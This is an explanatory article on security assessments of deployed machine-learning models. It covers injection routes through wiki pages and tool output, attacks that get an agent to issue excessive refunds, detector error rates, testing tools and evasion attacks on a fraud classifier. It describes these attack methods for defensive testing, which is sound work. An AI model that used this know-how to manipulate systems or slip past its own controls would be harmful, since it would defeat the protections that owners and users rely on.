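# Consulting services that assess and harden machine-learning models against attack

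## Deployed models and how attackers reach them

Companies that use machine-learning models, whether to screen card payments or to answer customers, can hire security specialists to attack the models. In these assessments, the testers work with the owner's permission and within agreed bounds, report which attacks succeeded, and repeat those attacks after the owner makes repairs. Part of the work is ordinary penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's network or website to show how a criminal would do it. Testing the model itself is less familiar work, because the model's behaviour comes from data and a programmer cannot find the mistake by reading through it line by line.

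### The model and the software around it

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. During training, a program runs the model on examples from a collection called the training data, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and anyone who has the file can copy, sell or alter it.

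A model file does nothing by itself. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a red team, an in-house group of testers who play the attacker, which treats the web server that hosts the model, the store that holds its training data, and the software that makes decisions from its output as parts of the machine-learning system. These parts depend on one another so closely that a break-in at one stage of development probably affects the stages before and after it. In one of the team's examples, an application passes text from a language model to a command that runs code, so an attacker who can influence the text can run code on the company's machine. The mistake is in the application, though retraining the model might make this rarer.

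*AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, tells testers to attack through the application's own interface, with the same filters, tools and permissions as in production. Testing the model alone can overstate or understate the risk. Filters may block an attack that would have worked on the model, and an application may give a usually reliable model enough power that even one failure in a thousand causes serious harm.

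### Fraud classifiers and language models

A predictive model assigns its input a category or a number. A bank's fraud classifier, for example, receives a row of fields for each payment, such as the amount, the country and the time since the last purchase, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, multiplies each field by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a number in that range. The model is trained on past payments labeled fraudulent or honest. The bank picks a threshold, and its software holds every payment that scores above it. Chatbots get more attention, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that predictive models still made up most industrial applications.

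An attacker can vary a payment until the classifier's score drops below the threshold. This can cost the bank a lot of money, but it is about all an attacker can do through the input. Text typed into the amount field cannot make the classifier perform a different task.

A language model continues the text it is given, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and starts again with the longer text. Training usually has two phases. Pretraining on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, produces a base model that continues whatever it receives. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set, such as conversations for a chat model or one company's old support tickets. A fine-tuned model still works by continuing text. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly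 available models, shows that if the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a chat model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it.

Different organisations often handle data collection, model training, fine-tuning and product development. The company whose name is on the product may never have seen the pretraining data and may have no way to inspect it.

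### One stream of text

An application that uses a language model assembles the model's input from several parts. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come first and set out the task, the tone and the rules. The user's message follows. Many applications also use retrieval, which searches a store of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the input, so that the model can answer from material that was not in its training data. A model that can also call tools, for instance to send email or change records, is an agent, and the application adds whatever the tools return to the input.

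All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's course on agents gives the example of a customer who asks for help with an order and then supplies the order number in a second message. The software joins the whole conversation so far into one string and sends it to the model again at every turn. Special markers show where each message starts and who sent it, but they are only a convention that the model learns in fine-tuning. Two chat models built from the same base model can use different markers.

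The markers are meant to show how much authority each piece of text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order, in which the system prompt outranks the user's message and the model treats text from a tool as information, never as instructions. The paper's experiments suggest that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can pass a customer's words to a database so that the database engine can never execute them as a command. A language model has no separate channel for such data, since for it there is "only ever 'next token'". Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to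 this lack of separation between instructions and data. Prompt injection exploits it by using text from an untrusted source to make the model follow an attacker's instructions.

### A support assistant

An online shop might build a customer-service assistant by fine-tuning a supplier's model on old tickets. The assistant reads customers' tickets, searches the shop's internal wiki, sends email and issues refunds.

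A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The application places the ticket after the system prompt, which contains the refund policy and a list of the available tools, and sends both to the model. The model outputs a request to search the wiki for the rules on damaged goods. The application runs the search, appends the pages it finds and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a refund request with an order number and an amount, which the application passes to the payment system. A third call to the model produces the email to the customer.

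The model only outputs text, and ordinary software turns that text into a payment. A rule in the system prompt that forbids refunds above the order price is therefore just more text in the model's input. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a demonstration agent of nearly this design, and an attacker with a $149 order who asks it for $10,000. According to Saboo and Dong, such a rule does not solve the problem, because system prompts are "soft constraints" that an injection can bypass and that may work differently after the next model update.

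The shop may also install a detector, a separate program or model that tries to flag malicious inputs or outputs. It could screen the ticket, the wiki pages, the refund request, or all of them. A detector typically gives each text a risk score, and the shop has to choose the score at which to block the text.

### Who could attack it

Four people have a way in, and each has a different kind of access. The terms for these are those of Vassilev and colleagues.

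- A customer has query access. They can send tickets, read the replies, and reword a failed attempt as often as the shop will put up with it.
- Someone who can edit a wiki page has resource control: they can change material that the model will read later. This might be an employee, a contractor or an outsider with a stolen password. They need never speak to the assistant. Their text sits on the page until a search brings it into some other person's conversation.
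- A contributor of training data has training data control. Nothing happens until the next training run, and the contributor may be a complete stranger to the shop. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace what they serve.
- A supplier of the model has model control, which is the power to change the weights themselves. The supplier need not be dishonest, since someone may have broken in there first.

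The list sorts kinds of access more than kinds of people, and one person can move between them. If the shop fine-tunes on closed tickets, every customer contributes training data. If support staff paste customers' descriptions of a fault into the wiki, one customer's words can appear in a stranger's conversation. Carelessness can also give an attacker model control. In one of NVIDIA's practice scenarios, a storage folder containing production models was left open to the public, and an outsider changed the files.

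OWASP wants testers to stay within these limits. To test the wiki route, they should make an edit that a real attacker could make, let the normal indexing pick it up, and check that a search returns the page before testing whether the model acts on it. Pasting the same text straight into the model's input would skip the steps where the attack might have failed.

The list does not include an attacker who breaks into the shop's web server through an unpatched program. That threat is real, but it belongs to conventional security testing because it doesn't involve the model.

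### Exposure, access and three rates

Exposure is what an attacker who can reach the system could achieve, how often, and with what harm. For systems that call tools, David C proposes judging harm pessimistically, as the worst that could follow from giving the attacker those tools directly. For the shop, that means every refund the payment system would accept and every address the email tool would send to. Frequency also matters, but it is not a substitute for assessing harm. An assistant that obeys planted instructions half the time but can only draft replies for a person to check may leave its owner less exposed than one that obeys them once in a hundred times but pays refunds without human review.

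A mitigation is any change meant to reduce exposure, whether in the model, in front of it or in the software around it. The term applies whether or not the change works, so an ineffective detector is still a mitigation.

How much the testers can see affects what they find. Testers with white-box access have the model's weights, while those with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. Vassilev and colleagues define the terms more broadly, by how much an attacker knows about the whole system, and call everything in between grey-box. Real engagements are often mixed. If the shop rents its model over the internet, it can't share the weights, but it can give the testers the system prompt and the code of the refund tool. An attacker may also have more access than the shop expects, because if the supplier publishes the weights, anyone can download them and practise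 attacks on their own copy.

Suppose the shop buys a detector that screens every text the assistant reads. Testers make 100 attempts to get a refund they aren't owed. The detector cuts the number that succeed from 30 to 6, so the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, falls from 30% to 6%. The testers also run the detector on 2,000 harmless texts and it flags 40, a false positive rate of 2%. A single job may involve ten texts, counting the ticket, the wiki pages and the order records. If false flags are independent, the chance of at least one in a job that size is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If one flag is enough to halt a job, an assistant that used to finish 45 of 50 harmless jobs will now finish about 37, a loss of useful function of about eight jobs.

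The false positive rate matters so much because attacks are rare. If the assistant reads 10,000 texts a day and ten of them contain attacks, a 2% rate means about 200 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, argues for judging them at a false positive rate of 1% for this reason. It set the threshold for that rate on the same harmless texts it then used for scoring, and acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better, since a company has to fix its threshold in advance. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes that a detector with acceptable overall accuracy may still be unfit for use if it blocks too many legitimate prompts.

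Studies of detectors often also report a false negative rate, which *PVDetector* (2026) defines as the share of attacks that the detector classifies as harmless. This rate differs from the attack success rate because an attack that the detector misses can still fail if the model does not act on it.

A defense can also reduce function without causing false positives. If a shop removes its agent's refund tool, the agent can't process any refunds, even though no detector raised a false alarm. It is better to count completed tasks directly, as *AgentDojo* (2024) does. This test environment for tool-calling agents measures the share of users' tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes properly under attack, and the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

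*CT0* (2026) compared several guards on 32 tasks, attacking each task in two fixed ways. With no guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 of the 64 attacked cases, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when it was not under attack. One guard reduced the attacker's successes to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 tasks without an attack. With another guard, the attacker succeeded twice and the agent completed 22 tasks without an attack. A third guard, a fixed set of text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 42 with no guard.

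## What a security assessment is and how an engagement runs

A security assessment consists of permitted attacks within agreed bounds, a report and a retest. The bounds set out which systems the testers may touch, what they may do to them, and when the work ends. Everyone who owns part of the target must give permission. OpenAI sells a testing service to large customers, and the service's documentation, *Red teaming*, limits submissions to assets that the customer owns or has express authority to test. The online shop may therefore need its model supplier's consent as well as its own management's.

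Firms sell this work under several names and disagree about what the names mean. According to 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), a penetration test looks for every possible vulnerability, while red teaming simulates a targeted attack to test how well the client detects it and responds. But in *AI Red Teaming*, the audit firm Schellman describes a search for vulnerabilities, which it lists under penetration testing. OWASP counts model security testing as one part of AI red teaming. Because usage varies, a buyer will learn more from a service's list of tasks than from its name.

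### How it differs from similar services

A conventional penetration test looks for mistakes in ordinary software, such as a missing password check, that an attacker can usually exploit every time, whereas an attack on a model may work in only six attempts out of a hundred. OWASP recommends doing penetration testing and model testing together on agents, because the server that connects an agent to its tools can have ordinary web flaws. Testing a model also requires different skills. In *Evolving red teaming for AI environments*, which announces IBM's testing service, Thompson warns that testers who lack data science skills may wrongly report a model as safe.

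A red-team exercise, as 7ASecurity uses the term, tests the client's people and alarms. The testers might spend a month trying to get one large refund from the shop without telling the support staff, mainly to see whether anyone notices. They can stop after finding one way in. In a security assessment, the staff usually know about the work, and the testers look for as many ways in as time allows.

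A benchmark evaluation, such as AgentDojo, runs the same tasks on many models so that people can compare the scores. AgentDojo's tasks do not include this shop's wiki or refund limits, so a good score for the supplier's model does not prove that the shop's assistant is safe to deploy.

A compliance audit compares a company's records with a rule. For example, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a German research institute's checklist for one part of the EU's AI law, asks whether a company has completed and recorded robustness tests. An auditor can answer these yes-or-no questions without carrying out an attack.

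With a scanner subscription, the client gets software and runs the attacks itself. Enkrypt AI, for instance, charges $149 or $1,499 a month for its standard paid plans, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a directory of such products. The subscription doesn't include an agreed scope or a person who must explain the results.

### Three hard cases

Promptfoo's *Red Teaming for AI Applications* advertises that Promptfoo, a widely used testing tool, can scan automatically for more than 50 types of vulnerability. If one of the shop's developers ran the scan overnight and filed the results, that alone would not be an assessment, even though the scan attacks the system with the owner's permission. Nobody would have decided which types matter for an assistant that pays refunds, checked whether the reported successes are real, or repeated the attacks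 after a repair.

The same scan can be part of an assessment if somebody does that work. In NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a consultant at a security firm picks by hand three Promptfoo checks that test whether users can perform actions or open records that their role does not allow. The stated aim is to test the application's access control completely. Prompts alone can't do that, because the model may refuse a request that the software behind it would have carried out.

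A week of manual attacks with the production filters switched off meets the definition if the testers report and retest, but it assesses a system no customer can reach. If 30 out of 100 attacks succeed with the filters off, anywhere from zero to 30 of them could succeed with the filters on. The results are still useful because they show what would happen if a filter failed or an attacker found wording that it misses. Since OWASP wants tests to match production, the testers should state the configuration in their report and repeat the successful attacks with the filters on before anyone quotes a success rate for the product.

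A questionnaire is a sensible way to begin a security assessment, because testers need the answers to plan their attacks. Even a long questionnaire is not an assessment by itself, because nobody attacks the system, and honest answers can be wrong. For example, the shop's manager may write that refunds have a limit, believing that the payment system enforces it, when the limit appears only in the system prompt.

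### The eight steps

OWASP divides an engagement into eight steps, but it describes each in only a line and does not specify who does the work. The table shows a workable way to divide that work between a client and an outside firm.

| Step | The client supplies | The testers supply | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define objectives and scope | The harms it most wants to prevent, its legal duties, written permission | Advice on what they can test in the time | Signed scope with rules for the testers |
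| 2. Understand the AI system | Architecture, system prompt, list of tools, test accounts | Interviews and a first exploration | Description of the system |
| 3. Identify potential threats | Knowledge of its users and its sensitive data | A list of every input that an attacker could reach | Threat model |
| 4. Develop attack scenarios | A decision on which outcomes are unacceptable | Attacks adapted to the system, each with a way to recognise success | Test plan |
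| 5. Execute the tests | A copy of the system that matches production, and a contact for emergencies | Manual and automated attacks | Logs of inputs, outputs and actions |
| 6. Assess the risk | The cost of each harm, and the alarms already in place | Success rates and instructions for reproducing each attack | Findings report |
| 7. Prioritise and mitigate | Engineers, and a decision on which risks to accept | Recommended repairs | Repair plan with the remaining risk |
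| 8. Validate the fixes | The repaired system and a list of changes | A repeat of the attacks | Retest report |

The early steps determine how much of the budget is spent on guesswork. A real attacker might need weeks to work out which tools the shop's assistant can call, but the shop can tell its testers in an hour. This makes the test only slightly less realistic, since attackers may eventually find out too. Schellman holds detailed planning sessions on the client's architecture before testing starts and bases its attack scenarios on them.

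OWASP recommends that testers confirm each control works under normal conditions before they attack it. If a configuration mistake has kept a shop's refund limit from ever working, an attacker's large refund will look like a successful manipulation of the model, and testers may suggest hardening the model when the configuration needs fixing.

For the sixth step, under OWASP's guidance on prompt injection, a system fails if the harm is too severe to accept given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set, so the likelihood is high wherever an attacker can type directly into the system. If an attack succeeds but sets off an alarm, the client may count a quick response in its favour. OWASP also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it seldom occurred in testing. For example, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance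 of success, a customer who sends the attack in 100 tickets has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The repair plan should deal with causes. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*, a security firm's description of its service, separates technical findings from "strategic recommendations", which address the root cause over the short, medium and long term. If a certain phrasing gets an excessive refund, the shop would do better to have the payment system reject any refund above the order price than to block that phrasing, since this also stops phrasings that nobody has tried.

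For the retest, the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, recommends rerunning the same cases after a repair and keeping the successful attacks as a permanent test set for later versions. It also cautions that a pass is evidence rather than proof, because the tests are finite and a model scores the results.

### Four layers of an agent

An agent can fail in places that a chat window doesn't show. For penetration tests of agents, OWASP divides the scope into four layers.

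- *Model reasoning.* Testers try to change what the model sets out to do, for example by planting instructions in a wiki page.
- *Tool execution.* They try to make a tool run without authorisation or with altered values, such as a refund to a different account.
- *Infrastructure.* They look for exposed passwords and keys, test the gateway through which the agent reaches other systems, and check that the agent cannot suppress or alter its own logs while under attack.
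- *Messages between agents.* They alter messages or pretend to be another agent. If the shop adds a second agent that approves large refunds, a forged request from the first might be enough to obtain one.

OWASP wants testers to check the tool layer without the model, by sending their own tool calls directly to the software that controls access. This shows where the refund limit is enforced, which the shop's manager got wrong in the questionnaire. If the payment system accepts an excessive refund, the limit exists only in the system prompt. The assistant's refusals alone would not reveal this, however many the testers recorded.

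OWASP asks for separate tests of single messages and long conversations, because a model that refuses a request at first may comply after ten gradual steps. It also asks for a test of whether a human reviewer will approve a bad request when the agent presents it as urgent or has already sent many others.

Testers rank the flaws they find in an agent by considering how much the agent can do on its own, whether an attack's effects last into later sessions, whether they can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo them.

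No engagement covers everything, so the client and testers should agree beforehand on the minimum coverage, including which layers to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. OWASP requires the testers to list whatever they did not test, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". Suppose the testers run out of time before they reach the route by which supplier PDFs enter the shop's wiki. If the report simply contained no findings about PDFs, a reader could conclude that the route was safe. Under OWASP's rule, the report lists the route as an open risk, and the shop can pay for more testing, close the route or accept the risk knowingly. The testers can mark a layer as not applicable if it does not exist, as with the fourth layer while the shop has only one agent.

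### What firms include in the service

Firms' service descriptions show how their assessments differ, though not how well they carry them out. TrustedSec's assessment is mainly manual and concentrates on where a language model connects to a web application. Its testers try to extract confidential data, trigger actions that the user has no right to perform, and plant instructions in material that the model will read. They also try to get malicious data into training or retraining. Schellman limits its service to generative AI, combines manual work with automated tools, and bases its scenarios on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications.

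Trail of Bits, a security engineering firm, offers a much broader service. It examines the software libraries used to build models, the origin of the data, the automated process that releases new versions, and the graphics processors. It also measures how well a client's models attack and defend computer systems, which is a benchmark evaluation and not a security assessment. IBM's service, which Thompson announced in 2024, covers applications, the platforms that host them, the development pipeline, and the models.

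The shop rents a finished model and connects it to a refund tool, so TrustedSec's scope probably suits it better than an inspection of graphics processors. A bank that trains its own fraud classifier should worry more about its data and pipeline, and most of Schellman's service would be irrelevant to it.

Trail of Bits criticises firms that work from a predefined checklist, which it says restricts what they can find. The criticism is fair for unusual systems, but with a checklist two testers will cover the same ground, and omissions are easy to see. In OWASP's approach, testers start with a standard set of attacks and adapt them to the system.

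The descriptions from TrustedSec, Trail of Bits and IBM do not mention a retest. A client who wants one should write it into the contract, along with a deadline for the repairs.

### What the tools automate

Three free tools come up often in this work. The first, garak, is a command-line scanner with more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. A probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, such as a leak of training data. Because a model's output varies, garak requests five responses to each prompt by default. Detectors then check every response for the failure, and garak reports the failure rate.

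People still have to interpret the pass rates. garak's *FAQ* states that the results do not have scientific validity. A higher pass rate on a given probe is better, but rates on different probes are not comparable. If the shop's assistant passes 90% of one probe's attempts and 70% of another's, the second weakness is not necessarily worse. Many detectors look for keywords or use a classifier, so somebody should also read a sample of the flagged responses in the logs, which contain every prompt, response and score.

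PyRIT, from Microsoft, is more a toolkit than a scanner. A tester can set a goal and have one language model play the attacker, which sends a message, reads the reply and revises its next attempt, while a separate scorer judges the replies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with OWASP, found that PyRIT handled sending, scoring and logging well. It put the tool's coverage of these core tasks above 95%, but at only 40% for checking what an agent does as a system and 30% for reporting. These percentages look more like expert judgement than measurement.

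The figure for agents is low because PyRIT reads the agent's text but doesn't observe its tool calls. If the shop's assistant replies that it has issued a refund, PyRIT can score the reply but can't tell whether any money moved, so the testers have to connect the payment records themselves. They also have to choose the attacking and scoring models, which takes effort because many models refuse to write attacks. PyRIT exports data, and a person turns it into a report. Some of the Alliance's complaints about difficulty may be out of date, since Microsoft's *PyRIT* now describes a one-command scanner, a graphical interface and the ability to test an application through its web page.

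Promptfoo automates the most. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the user describes the application and its policies, gives the tool access, and selects the types of vulnerability and styles of attack. Promptfoo then generates and sends attacks, uses a language model to grade the replies, and writes follow-up attacks based on the results. It stops when it finds a vulnerability or reaches a limit on attempts, and it reports findings with a severity and suggested repairs. Stopping early is efficient for finding weaknesses, but testers must repeat a successful attack to estimate how often it works. A general tool also can't determine how much a wrong refund costs this shop.

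When Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, it said that automation was necessary for scale but did not replace manual probing, which often finds blind spots. Attack tools have improved a great deal since then, but the remaining tasks still need people because they are mostly decisions about the client's business.

### Who owns the tools and the testers

All three tools belong to companies that sell AI products. NVIDIA maintains garak and Microsoft maintains PyRIT. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to the Agent Security Index. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own evaluation product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead.

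Some testing companies have also been acquired. The Agent Security Index's November 2026 list names Zscaler, a security company, as the owner of SPLX, and Anaconda, a software company, as the owner of Enkrypt AI. CrowdStrike, another security company, had agreed to buy Dreadnode but had not completed the deal. TrustedSec formed a looser tie with OpenAI by joining its Daybreak Defense Network in October.

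A company that sells models and also owns the test has a reason to make its own models look good. TinyFish's newsletter article *OpenAI buys Promptfoo* argues that Promptfoo's neutrality was the product, and notes that an OpenAI model grades the red-team results by default. TinyFish's *Who owns the trust layer* compares this arrangement to credit rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies they rated. On this view, commercial incentives gradually affect what testers examine, even if nobody acts in bad faith. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence of skewed results. The comparison also applies to independent consultants, since they are paid by the companies whose systems they test and want to be hired again.

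In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo say they expect access to OpenAI's research on models and the systems that run them to improve the tool. They promise to keep it open source and to support other companies' models. NVIDIA makes a similar case for in-house testers. Its red team combines security specialists with data scientists, and NVIDIA calls the gain in learning and effectiveness undeniable, although it is judging its own team. In-house testers can study a system before release, with its weights and source code, and can return to it the next week.

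On balance, shared ownership is a minor problem when a company uses the tool to find flaws, because the client can reproduce a real flaw whoever owns the scanner. It becomes a serious problem when somebody relies on a clean result, for instance to choose between OpenAI's model and a competitor's. The client can then have another company's model grade the same logs, or pay an outside tester to attack a sample of what passed. Formal rules also help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduces a programme that brings outside research groups into the company to examine its models, includes protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cool-off periods and dispute resolution. An ordinary client could, at no cost, ask its testing firm to disclose conflicts of interest.

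### Why clients commission assessments

The most obvious reason to commission an assessment is to find a damaging mistake before a criminal does, but there are also commercial reasons. Webster and D'Angelo say that security tests and similar checks were the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies. Schellman sells its assessments partly as a way to show customers, partners and regulators that the client has taken care. A client with this motive may prefer a narrow scope and a short list of findings, which is another reason to insist that the report list the untested areas.

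Legal duties are growing slowly. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. After a postponement, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

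Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security against attack but does not prescribe a particular attack test. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures "where appropriate" against poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Synack, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, interprets this as a need for adversarial testing. Synack sells such testing, but its reasoning is sound, because a company can hardly show that a system resists attack without attacking it. It is less clear how much testing would be enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

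The European standards organisation ETSI covers a wider range of systems. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies to deep neural networks, including generative AI, but is not meant for academics who build systems only for research. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, an earlier version set out 13 principles and 72 more detailed ones across five phases, from design to end of life.

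The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a risk-management framework for AI and a companion document on generative AI, AI 600-1. Schellman cites the framework as a basis for its method, and TrustedSec cites the companion. Both are voluntary guidance, so neither requires a company to commission a test. A firm that cites them is describing how it works and is not offering a certificate.

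## The threats an assessment covers

Before testers write any attacks, they and the client have to decide which threats the system faces. They can distinguish most threats by asking when an attacker acts, what they can access, what they know, and what they want.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those made during training and those made on a deployed model. They also distinguish kinds of access more finely than by whether the attacker is a customer, a wiki editor, a data contributor or a supplier. An attacker may control the source code of the training software, for instance through an open-source library. Someone who supplies training examples may or may not control the labels. For example, a fraudster can make odd payments, but the bank's investigators decide which to mark as fraud. The attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. The attacker may want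 to make the system unavailable, make it behave wrongly, or learn something confidential. Generative models add a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting round the limits on what the model may produce.

| Attack | When | What the attacker touches | What they need to know | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: changing an input so that the model misjudges it | After deployment | Their own input | Anything from the outputs alone to the full weights | A wrong decision |
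| Model extraction: copying a model through its answers | After deployment | Queries | The kind of task it does | A working copy |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a record was in the training data | After deployment | Usually queries | The record in question | A fact about a person or document |
| Training-data leakage: getting the model to repeat what it learned from | After deployment | Queries | Often the start of the text | The text itself |
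| Indirect prompt injection | After deployment | A document, web page or tool result | That the model will read it | An action, private data or an outage |
| Jailbreak | After deployment | Their own message | Little | Forbidden output |
| Resource exhaustion: making the model do needless work | After deployment | Queries | Little | A slow or expensive service |
| Training-data poisoning | Before or during training | Training examples | That someone will train on them | Bad behaviour later |

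### Three public catalogues

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy mainly defines terms. It gives each class of attack an identifier, so two firms can check that they mean the same thing by "evasion". It deliberately leaves out attacks that look like traditional hacking, including those on the platform that hosts a model.

ATLAS, from the US research non-profit MITRE, describes how attacks unfold. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders operate inside company networks. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics (an attacker's goals at each stage), about 101 techniques for reaching them, and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and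 Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. It also describes a move to monthly releases, so any count of techniques will soon be out of date.

The ATLAS case studies are in a sense real attacks on real systems, as CyberDefenders describes them, but several record researchers' demonstrations. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the ATLAS cases they cite on evading malware detectors and an email filter did not lead to attacks by criminals. A case study shows that an attack is possible, but a tester should check who carried it out before treating that kind of attack as common.

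OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications sets priorities. The edition in force is the 2026 one, which OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) dates to 3 August. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with the project, gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs
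4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search behind retrieval
10. Improper output handling

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the new edition of the list kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them, so the same number can refer to different threats. LLM08 now means hidden context exposure, but a year earlier it meant vector and embedding weaknesses (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*). A firm that bases its scenarios on the list, as Schellman does, should state which year's edition it uses.

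The ranking is mostly opinion. A vote of practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. The list's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This may well be right, but the count can't confirm it, since few incidents would also be recorded if criminals seldom tried the attack. The ranks are a reasonable order in which to consider threats, but they don't measure how likely each one is.

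OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. According to Invicti, this list covers models that act, while the other covers models that are components of an application. The shop's assistant both answers questions and pays refunds, so its testers need both lists.

### Evasion

Let x be an input, such as the row of fields for one payment, and let f(x) be the class that the model assigns to it. An evasion attack looks for a change d such that

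f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the largest size allowed. The L0 norm measures size as the number of fields changed, the L2 norm as the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm as the largest change in any one field. In a targeted attack, the new class must also be one the attacker chose. With only two classes, fraudulent and honest, this requirement makes no difference.

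Suppose a bank screens payments for fraud with a logistic regression classifier that uses three fields, scaled so that their units are comparable. The weights are 1.2 for the amount, −0.8 for the age of the account and −1.5 for the time since the last purchase. A thief's payment has a total of 0.9, which converts to a score of 0.71, and the bank holds anything above 0.5. If the thief can change each field by up to 0.3, the total can fall by at most 0.3 × (1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5) = 1.05. That would lower the score to 0.46, and the payment would go through.

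The attack works mathematically but fails in practice, because the thief can't make a stolen account older. Changing only the amount and the timing lowers the total by 0.81, which brings the score down only to 0.52, so the bank still holds the payment.

OWASP's evasion test begins by checking whether an attack is feasible. Testers work out how far an input could differ from normal before a filter or a human reviewer would notice, and use that as the limit e. They also check whether an attacker could produce the input at all. For instance, if a system takes its pictures directly from a low-resolution camera, an attacker can't make precise changes to single pixels.

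One form the search can take is a perfect-knowledge, or white-box, attack, in which testers use the model's weights to compute which direction of change to the input most increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, moves the input a small step in that direction, brings it back within the limit if it has gone past it, and repeats. OWASP lets testers skip this attack when a real attacker could not get the weights. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box testing as a way to examine the worst case. If the bank can easily hand over its weights, the attack seems worth running even when a real attacker could not get them, because if a thorough search finds nothing feasible, a less informed attacker is less likely to succeed.

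In a zero-knowledge attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and uses them to adjust the input step by step. This is easier when the model returns a score than when it returns only a label, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP therefore asks whether the system can limit or stop this process, for example by restricting how many queries each customer may send.

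In a transfer attack, testers find inputs that cause mistakes in a surrogate, a different model that does the same or a similar task, and then try those inputs on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes.

OWASP illustrates the sequence with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the perfect-knowledge attack because an outsider is very unlikely to steal the model. The zero-knowledge attack produces some misleading images, but most are not feasible, and the feasible ones cause only harmless errors. No existing model does a similar task, so the tester has no ready-made surrogate, but a database of horse photographs with ages is available. The risk analysis assumes an attacker with machine-learning experience and several days to work, so the tester trains a surrogate on the database and runs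 projected gradient descent against it. Several of the resulting images fool the surrogate, and some of those also fool the target. The system fails the test because one of the images that fool the target would cause unacceptable harm.

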